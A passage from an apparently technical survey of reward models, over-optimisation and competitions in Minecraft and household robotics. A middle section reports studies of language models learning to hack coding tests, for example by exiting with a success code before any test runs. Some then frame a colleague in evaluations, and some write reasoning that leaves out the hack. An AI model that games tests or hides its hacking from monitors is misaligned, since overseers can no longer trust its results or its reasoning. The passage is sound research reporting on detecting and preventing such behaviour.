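The reward model scores success highest, and success becomes much more common. But the robot also opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often, because that outcome scores 0.75, far above the average of 0.38. Both outcomes replace attempts that scored badly. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts.

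Stronger training (a lower β) would eventually favour success, because success scores slightly higher than the wrong drawer. At β = 0.05, success reaches 77 per cent and the wrong drawer falls back to 23 per cent. If the wrong drawer scored 0.85 instead, success would rise to 40 per cent at β = 0.3, fall to 31 per cent at β = 0.05, and almost disappear at β = 0.01. A designer who stopped at β = 0.3 would think the training had worked.

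### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, ran this experiment with a simulated robot arm. An attempt succeeded if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if it fell short of that and pulled the upper drawer, which started partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. Each training run started with a policy that had learned only from demonstrations and gave it 5,040 attempts. Robometer, a general reward model, scored each attempt from eight video frames and the instruction. Control runs instead used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

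Over five runs, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true measurement raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward 8B, another general reward model, had a similar effect to Robometer, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

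The researchers then ran three of the trained policies for each reward on a real arm, without further training.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
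| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The last row is a repair, described below. Each figure for the real arm comes from 120 attempts, too few to separate the trained policies by success rate. However, the 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the true measurement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. Task success rose during training, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures were wrong-drawer failures, and most of the other 352 scored low.

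Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings under different instructions to find out what Robometer had missed. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's broad training enabled it to recognise a drawer being opened, but not to identify which drawer the instruction meant.

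### Predicting the failure before training

A designer can apply the rule from the worked example before training, because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. Someone labels those attempts, the reward model scores them, and the designer checks whether the unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it would replace.

Identifying those attempts takes care. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by position, so decoy stacks would mostly replace correct stacks rather than attempts that stacked nothing. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase if a nearly red decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes swapped places.

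Both predictions held. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the second. In a third arrangement, which mixed nearly red and blue decoys, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks again fell to zero. The check was right in all nine such studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training.

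The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in one training run. But it would not find a failure that nobody had imagined, because someone has to think of an unwanted outcome before they can label it. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

### Repairing the general judge or replacing it

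Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without collecting any labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the video frames again and scored them with Robometer. In the new frames, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. Training on these scores did about as well as training on the true measurement, as the table shows. In the first stacking arrangement, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared.

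A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs a simulator during training, and it hides any damage to unnamed objects. If the arm knocked over a glass of water on its way to the drawer, the re-rendered frames would still show the glass upright. The method therefore suits cases where a robot acts on the wrong object, but it would prevent Robometer from detecting when a robot violates many of a designer's unstated wishes.

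A control experiment in the paper's appendix compares Robometer with a judge trained for a single task. The judge was a simple classifier that estimated the chance of success from the policy's own camera features. It learned from 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, 91 of them successes. The researchers used each reward to train policies from a second starting policy, which opened the correct drawer in 23.0 per cent of attempts and the wrong one in 16.6 per cent.

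| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Task-specific classifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| The two scores multiplied | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |
| True measurement | +13.3 points | −1.6 points |

On this task, 384 correct labels were more useful than Robometer's million recordings, and adding Robometer to the classifier did not measurably help. The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12, so the rule predicts that training will not make these failures more common.

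The comparison favours the classifier in two ways. Many of its 384 examples came from policies that the researchers had already trained, some of them against learned rewards, so they probably included the failures that such training produces. Luo and colleagues also kept Robometer frozen and gave it no examples of this task. Finetuning had greatly improved Robometer's rankings in the earlier result, so the same 384 labels, which a person could supply in a few hours, might have fixed it.

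### When more training makes the result worse

In a separate set of experiments, Luo and colleagues continued optimising until success fell. The policy turns random noise into movements, and this time they left it unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In two runs that used Robometer's scores, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising a policy so strongly for an imperfect reward that its behaviour departs from the designer's intent.

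In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimisation develops in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

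They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score R followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a reflects the early gains and b the rate at which errors erode them. In the first formula, R peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, since each step starts from where the last one ended.

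More comparisons and larger reward models improved the result, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the score at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised about as much, and its score peaked at nearly the same distance. By contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. The findings may differ because weak agents cannot exploit some loopholes. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes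 of policy, so their result is weak evidence that larger models are safe to optimise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

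A designer also needs to know how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the limit by 41 per cent. The allowed divergence should therefore grow slowly too, in line with log M. If it grows faster, the extra optimisation acts on errors.

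To test the formula, the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, again made by a larger model in place of people. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. A fuller version replaces log M with log(pM), where p is a rough measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. If pretraining raised p tenfold, it would help as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. However, the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, which leaves out much of what a pretrained reward model might learn from a comparison.

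### Language models that cheat on tests

Developers often train coding models by running tests on the programs the models write. If the tests have a flaw, a model can learn to earn a high score by exploiting it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a program can exit with the code that signals success before any test has run.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) used problems where they could check both whether a program passed the tests and whether its answer was mathematically correct. Models learned to hack when as little as 1 per cent of the finetuning examples were hacks. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of problem.

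The formula for the penalised optimum suggests why rare hacks matter most on hard problems. It gives hacks and honest solutions the same weight if they pass the same tests, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model. If a model starts with honest solutions in 20 per cent of attempts and hacks in 1 per cent, honest solutions remain twenty times as common as hacks. On a harder problem, where it starts with honest solutions in only 0.1 per cent of attempts and hacks still in 1 per cent, hacks remain ten times as common.

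In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack coding tasks could also lead a model to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. They first told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models: two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. When the prompt described three hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When the information about the hacks came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

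The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that learned from documents, misaligned answers averaged 5.7 to 12.8 per cent across the tests, mostly because of one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague in 65 and 39 per cent of cases. In another set-up, which combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than a copy trained on tasks without loopholes.

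For two of the models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. Some of the later misconduct may therefore have come from the documents' descriptions of hacks rather than from rewards for hacking.

A stronger KL penalty didn't reliably prevent hacking either. In a pair of runs with the smaller Olmo model, the run with the penalty hacked about as often as the run without it, but its written reasoning more often left out the hack. Two runs can't establish the cause, but the penalty may have kept the reasoning close to that of an honest programmer while the reward changed the program. If so, a designer who monitors the reasoning could mistake the omission for an improvement.

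### Describing the flaw in the prompt

If a designer knows that the tests have a loophole but can't close it, they can change the training prompt to ask the model to exploit the loophole, and leave that request out of later prompts. This is inoculation prompting, the remedy already described for finetuning on insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Nevan Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings. In one, they finetuned a Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. With an ordinary prompt, the model learned to cheat. When they instead asked in the training prompt for code that "should only work on the provided test case", the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts they tried, it even solved more than it had before training, probably because it still learned correct syntax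 and how to follow the format from the cheating solutions.

The other settings involved less deliberate flaws. In one set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating, so a model could learn to base its ratings on the topic instead of the opinion. Stating this pattern in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flawed data. Stating a false pattern, such as one about shoe size, worked much worse, so the instruction has to describe the actual flaw.

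In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues report changes in the model's probabilities that fit the earlier explanation that examples matching the prompt require less change to the model. The method also removes an ambiguity. Without the request, the examples fit both "cheat" and "do what the prompt asks". Adding the request makes "do what the prompt asks" enough to explain them. A designer could apply the method to the contractors' long stares by labelling those recordings "make a waterfall, then stand still until time runs out".

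Small changes in a prompt's wording can make a large difference. When the data taught a model to agree with users about maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that produces the most unwanted behaviour before training, which predicted success fairly well in four of five cases. The method can also become less effective as training continues, and it made two of six models more likely to obey later requests for the bad behaviour.

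Both papers tested only finetuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which examples the model produces. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in the misalignment that follows reward hacking when developers used inoculation in production training. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained the smaller Olmo model once with each of six prompts. It learned to hack under all of them, and did so soonest when instructed to. On two of the tests, misconduct was highest after training with inoculation prompts.

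Single runs are weak evidence in these experiments. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same model could start misbehaving several hundred training steps apart, and some did not misbehave within the 2,000 steps allowed. The comparison between Olmo prompts could therefore largely reflect chance, and the reported benefit in production systems needs to be tested with repeated runs on other models.

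Dubiński and colleagues found that certain prompts bring the bad behaviour back, and two newer methods try to avoid this. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that may contain the bad behaviour, and trains on a small clean set with ordinary prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small removable set of weights, which the developer first trains on other data to produce only the bad behaviour. The basic version suppresses that behaviour strongly, but the model also learns less of what the designer wanted.

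### Whether pretraining protects against a wrong reward

All of these language models learned to exploit a flawed test despite their pretraining, except the GPT-OSS models that had only documents to learn from. But pretraining may affect how much other behaviour changes as a result. The robot trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer more often, but there is no reason to expect other misconduct from it. Rewarding a language model for one kind of cheating could also strengthen other kinds of misconduct, as finetuning on insecure code did.

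The differences between models suggest that this spread is not automatic. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* finetuned models on some exploits from a set of 26 kinds and tested them on others. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when asked to hack, whereas GPT-OSS models did so without being asked. Yet in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the larger GPT-OSS model showed little general misconduct after learning to hack. A model can evidently learn to exploit coding tests in many ways without becoming malicious elsewhere. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-OSS before either experiment, so the difference can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

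Inoculation depends on the same broad knowledge, because the model has to connect a sentence about the flaw with the flaw itself. The designer still has to know about the flaw, just as with the drawer robot. None of these experiments directly tested whether pretraining protects against a wrong reward. A direct test would give the same wrong reward to agents with equal skill at the task but different amounts of pretraining.

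Until somebody runs that test, the most useful comparison for a designer is with a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on the same tasks but with the loopholes closed. Golechha and colleagues included this comparison and found that their smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misconduct even with the loopholes closed. Without the second copy, they would have blamed all of the drift on hacking.

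## Competitions: Minecraft tasks judged by people and simulated household tasks

A researcher who compares two methods often knows one better and tunes it more carefully. Competitions reduce this problem because each team works on the method it believes in and all teams face the same tasks. In BASALT, agents perform tasks in Minecraft and people judge which agent did better. In BEHAVIOR, a simulated robot does household chores and a program checks the result. Teams in both contests had much stronger pretrained models in the second edition than in the first.

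### How BASALT scores a fuzzy task

BASALT's three tasks besides the waterfall are to find a cave and stop inside it, to pen at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village. The two village tasks also forbid harming the village, for example by taking animals from an existing pen.

A judge watches two agents attempt the same task in the same world, then picks the better attempt or calls a draw. The organisers convert these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of games. They then rescale the ratings on each task:

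score = (rating − μ) / max(σ, 1).

Here μ is the average rating in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. The denominator never falls below 1, so tiny differences between near-identical agents don't turn into large ones. A team's final score is its average over the four tasks.

Teams could use any method, including hand-written code. The organisers checked the leading entries by retraining them from the submitted code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

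### 2021: starting from scratch

In 2021, teams had demonstrations of each task but no pretrained Minecraft agent, so their agents had to learn even basic movement from scratch. Shah and colleagues report that three teams finished far ahead of the rest, with scores of 0.67 (KAIROS), 0.61 (Obsidian) and 0.55 (NotYourRL). The fourth team scored 0.05, and the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline scored −0.21. The organisers say a second round of judging might have ranked the top three differently.

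KAIROS wrote much of its solution by hand. The team labelled about 82,000 images and trained a classifier to recognise things such as caves, mountains and animals. It trained a separate policy on the demonstrations, but only to move around. A hand-written program switched between this policy and scripted actions. In the cave task, for instance, the script ended the episode once the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its other three scores were between −0.23 and 0.15.

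Obsidian used IQ-Learn, the variant of inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, and collected no human data beyond the demonstrations. Its network kept a memory of earlier frames, which allowed the agent to stay near the waterfall after pouring the water and end the episode there.

The team NotYourRL ran out of time to collect human preferences, so it generated them by rule and trained a reward model on them. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training an agent on that reward did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team therefore submitted an agent trained by imitation alone, which still came third.

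The failure is probably due to the rules, which always ranked human clips above the agent's. A model can learn to tell the two apart by how smoothly the view moves, without learning what an animal pen is. The organisers also suspect that the examples were easy to distinguish but carried little information about the task. Tien and colleagues' robots failed in a similar way, as their reward models predicted comparisons well but still led to bad behaviour.

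NotYourRL had no human comparisons, so this result doesn't show that such comparisons are useless. None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed it. No method made much difference on the house-building task, where every score was between −0.12 and 0.18.

### How OpenAI made VPT

Before the 2022 contest, OpenAI released VPT, a policy pretrained on Minecraft videos from the internet. These videos show the screen but not the keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning has no actions to predict. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to fill in the missing actions.

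They first paid contractors to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, which produced about 2,000 hours of labelled video. They used it to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action at step t from the whole clip:

p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T).

Here o₁ to o_T are all the frames, including those after step t. A policy has to choose its action from the frames up to the present:

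π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t).

Seeing the later frames makes the problem much easier. If a tree block breaks a moment later, the player was evidently hitting it. Without those frames, a policy has to predict whether the player will decide to hit the tree. In the researchers' tests, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as behavioural cloning. It correctly identified 90.6 per cent of key presses in new recordings.

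The team then collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered out clips with channel logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours, and behavioural cloning on those labels produced VPT, which has 500 million parameters. Further tests suggested that the labelling step would have worked nearly as well with 100 hours of contractor recordings as with 2,000. The researchers estimate that 100 hours would cost about $2,000, whereas paying people to record as much play as they found online would have cost millions.

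VPT learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and explore villages. It takes only past frames as input, so a designer cannot tell it what to do. Baker and colleagues tried adding the spoken commentary from the videos as an input, but this made the model only weakly steerable. Designers therefore usually finetune VPT to give it a goal.

This worked well for a goal that a program could score. An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably. The researchers then finetuned VPT on videos of players starting new games, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes, in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute episodes. It also needed a KL penalty to keep it close to the pretrained policy. Without one, it forgot later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while practising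 earlier ones.

### 2022: starting from VPT

The 2022 organisers gave teams VPT, new demonstrations and a baseline made by finetuning VPT on those demonstrations with behavioural cloning. They also had two expert players and a random agent attempt the tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores, some of which follow.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
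|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Finetuned VPT baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
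| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The retrospective's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which doesn't match its own table.)

GoUp divided each task into finding a target and acting on it. A finetuned VPT walked the agent around during the search, and the team labelled about 26,000 images to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Once a detector found its target, a hand-written script took over. To build a house, the script ran fixed sequences of moves for the pillars, walls and door. GoUp therefore used broad pretraining for the general skill of walking, while its programmers read the task description and wrote most of the goal into the code.

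Both years' winning entries relied heavily on hand-written code. The organiser had bet that anyone willing to code the waterfall task by hand would finish sooner by learning from demonstrations. The contests don't settle that bet, because both winners also learned from human data, but they show that a programmer's knowledge still helped a great deal when a pretrained model was available.

The next two teams used VPT mainly to encode the screen. UniTeam copied expert actions from the most similar recorded scene, and searched for a new match whenever the two scenes became too different, or after 128 steps at most. The third-placed team, voggite, trained a small policy on VPT's encodings and gave extra weight to rare actions. The extra weight addresses the weakness of behavioural cloning noted at the start, that actions such as pouring the water take up only a few steps of a demonstration. The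 team also wrote a rule that started the next stage, in which the agent climbs down to take its picture, once the agent had poured the bucket.

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, tried something closer to what the organisers had hoped for. It combined IQ-Learn with a reward model attached to VPT, and people compared videos of the agent's attempts while it trained. The team came ninth, scoring 0.04 below the baseline. That difference is too small to show that the preferences did harm, and KAIROS beat the baseline on the cave and house tasks, but the feedback brought no measurable benefit overall. KABasalt, which also worked on a reward model, came eleventh.

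The contest allowed little human feedback or training time for this method. Each team had ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks and four days to train its agents on a single graphics processor. The BEDD judges took an average of 5.4 minutes per pair of videos, and at that rate ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons. Judges would be faster if asked only which video is better, but the videos can last several minutes. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons of clips lasting a second or two to teach one backflip.

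### What changed between the two years

The winning scores of 0.67 and 0.73 are on different scales, because each score depends on who else took part, so the higher score doesn't show progress. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 22 and 24. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best agent is one standard deviation above the mean and scores 1.0. If a human with a rating of 34 joins, the mean rises to 25 and the standard deviation to 6.2, and the same agent scores −0.16 even though its rating is still 24.

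The judges also changed. In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors, who called 80 per cent of comparisons a draw. In 2022 the judges were 65 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to justify each choice in writing. Draws fell to between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The agents may have become easier to tell apart, or the new judges may have judged more carefully. Finding out would require the same judges to watch agents from both years.

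The organisers' observations are more informative than the scores. They report that all the 2022 agents could move around the Minecraft world, and that the agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. This would be expected if VPT provided general movement skills but the designer still had to supply the goal.

Comparisons within 2022 are also sound, and they show a large gap between the best agent and both human experts. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues use the judges' answers to the detailed questions to break down this gap. GoUp created waterfalls, the part of the task a programmer could specify, at a rate fairly close to that of the human players. It did poorly on the fuzzier parts, which were choosing a location and taking a good picture. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves but often failed to find one, which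 suggests that its cave detector was the weak point.

### Newer agents on the same tasks

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse VPT's order with an approach they call Mirror, which learns what should happen on the screen before learning which keys make it happen. They started from a 14-billion-parameter video model, trained it on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and finetuned it on the BASALT demonstrations, without the recorded actions. Given the recent frames, the model generates the next few frames of an expert's attempt.

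A second network then estimates which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. Its estimates are random at first, but the agent carries them out, observes what happens, and learns which action caused which change. As the estimates improve, the agent can follow the generated video further into the task. The agent played for only five hours of game time per task and received no reward.

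Ryu and colleagues scored each attempt as a success or a failure, and retested older agents in the same way.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions from VPT's contractors | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Finetuned VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four other pretrained Minecraft models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
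| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

In these tests, only Mirror made and photographed waterfalls entirely through learned behaviour, since GoUp's waterfalls came from its script. Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to do so, but Obsidian's agent, which they did not retest, had already learned in 2021 to pour the water, stay nearby and end the episode. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) suggests that finetuned VPT fails partly because its policy has access to only a short stretch of recent frames, which hinders long plans. Once those frames no longer show the water being poured, the policy has little information about when to take the picture. Mirror's video model can use more than five minutes of past frames, enough to cover a whole waterfall attempt.

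The four other models, including STEVE-1 and JARVIS-VLA, had trouble following the task descriptions, so stating the goal in a prompt was not enough. All four are specialised Minecraft models, and the comparison did not include a general-purpose language model such as GPT-6 Astra.

The samples are small. The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which matches the eleven test worlds BEDD specifies for each task. Mirror's 36 per cent would then be 4 waterfalls in 11 attempts, too few to reliably distinguish Mirror from an agent that made none.

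A success rate also leaves out much of what the judges cared about. GoUp built a house in 91 per cent of attempts, close to the human rate of 100 per cent, but the judges in 2022 scored its houses 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two experts. Similarly, Mirror's success rate doesn't measure how beautiful its waterfalls were.

### BEHAVIOR: chores with exact goals

BEHAVIOR avoids this problem by defining success completely in advance. Each task has a list of conditions, such as whether an object is in the right container or an appliance is on. A robot scores 1 if it meets them all. Otherwise its score is

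Q = conditions met / all conditions.

A robot that meets three of four conditions therefore scores 0.75. The robot has two arms and a wheeled base, and acts on images from cameras on its head and wrists. The organisers supply 200 human demonstrations of every task. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks and allowed twice the average human time for each. The 2026 contest kept those tasks, added 50 more, and cut the limit to one and a half times the human time.

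The two best teams of 2025 both finetuned π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the robot experiments, and earned similar average Q-scores of 0.260 and 0.251. *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the runner-up, also tests how the number of training tasks affects the result. The team trained π0.5 on demonstrations of 1, 7, 10 or all 50 tasks, then counted the tasks on which the policy succeeded at least once. After training on a single task, it succeeded on only two, and the count rose with each larger set.

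The team concludes that training on one task is not enough for long chores. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count covers all 50 tasks. A policy trained on seven of them has no demonstrations of the other 43, so a policy trained on more tasks would do better even if practice at one task never helped with another. The policies trained on several tasks were also trained for 50,000 steps, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for those trained on one. Toyota's comparison, which tested specialists and finetuned generalists on the same task, is more direct evidence on the designer's question.

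Exact goals also let Qu and colleagues collect more training data without more human work. They moved the robot's starting position slightly, had the policy attempt the tasks, and added its successful attempts to the training set. After three rounds and some rebalancing of the tasks, the average Q-score on their validation set rose from 0.192 to 0.345. The method works only if the simulator can recognise a success.

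### One policy for 100 tasks, or several

The 2026 winner, The North Star, reached a Q-score of 0.683, and the runner-up reached 0.615. The 2025 winners returned with a single learned policy for all 100 tasks. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that this policy scored 0.392 overall and 0.371 on the 50 old tasks. Their previous entry had scored 0.260 on those 50 tasks, with four separate policies and more time. They can't say how much of the gain came from the 50 extra tasks, because they also trained for longer, changed the model and fixed bugs.

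This policy covers 100 chores, but a designer can't give it a new goal in words because it takes no written instructions. Each task has its own learned list of numbers that specifies which chore to do. To add a task, the team averaged the lists for similar old tasks to get a starting list, then trained on demonstrations of the new task.

Other teams raised their scores by specialising after the shared training. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which scored 0.434 with one policy for all 100 tasks and 0.494 after the team added 17 LoRA adapters, each for five or six tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.452 for one shared model on 50 tasks and 0.576 for policies specialised by task.

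Neither comparison isolates the effect of specialising. The adapters from He and colleagues, for example, had 40,000 further training steps and used successful attempts from Qu and colleagues' policy. But the adapters may have helped as finetuning helped Toyota's robots, by making it clearer which task to do. Seventeen of the chores begin in the same kitchen, so the first image doesn't show which one the designer wants. The team put tasks that start in the same room into different groups, so no adapter had to distinguish between them.

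Broader training may also have improved recovery from mistakes. None of Larchenko and colleagues' demonstrations were meant to teach recovery, but their policy often picked up an object it had dropped and continued. In one run, it put down a rubbish bin too early and then placed a can inside, skipping the usual step of picking up the bin. The team had observed in 2025 that policies trained on one task did not try to recover. These observations come from videos, with no count of how often recovery worked.

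As in the waterfall recordings, demonstrators often continued after finishing the task. The 2025 policy trained on those extra frames and often stopped before reaching the goal. For 2026, the team cut each recording at the moment of success. In a review of ten tasks, failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, though the team had also changed other parts of the training.

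### The bacon on the lower shelf

The new policy did significantly worse on only one of the 50 old tasks, cooking bacon, where the score fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In 7 of the 10 test homes, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations, a change that a person would handle by looking at the other shelves.

This looks like a clear case of distribution shift, and Larchenko and colleagues think it contributed to the fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also scored zero in the other three homes. The changes to the model or its training may have damaged this skill in some other way. A designer who looked only at the average over all tasks, which went up, would have missed the problem.

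Nothing in the 199 demonstrations showed that the height of the shelf was irrelevant. Experience with 99 other tasks, many of which involve opening fridges and picking things up, did not teach the policy this either, at least not in a form it could act on. A few demonstrations with the tray on other shelves might have helped more than another hundred with the tray in the same place.

### A language model that practises

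Larchenko and colleagues used a very different agent for 14 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, controlled the robot by writing short programs. It could request camera images and robot readings, measure the position of anything in view, and set a target for the arms, grippers or base. Ordinary control software then worked out the movements.

The team first tried giving Astra a smaller role. The learned policy controlled the robot, another OpenAI model watched for trouble, and Astra took over for short recoveries. The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. It then wrote notes for the monitoring model on how earlier attempts at each task had failed. On two tasks that require attaching parts, the system still scored zero in all eight attempts.

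The team then had Astra prepare for each task by practising it. At the start of practice, Astra received the instruction, the exact goal conditions, human demonstrations with their recorded actions, and lessons it had written down on other tasks. It then worked through a loop:

1. List the difficult parts of the task, such as grasping an object or opening a door.
2. Save the state of the simulator just before one of these parts.
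3. Attempt the part and check which goal conditions now hold.
4. After several failures, step through two or three demonstrations, compare the person's movements with its own, and try again from the saved state.
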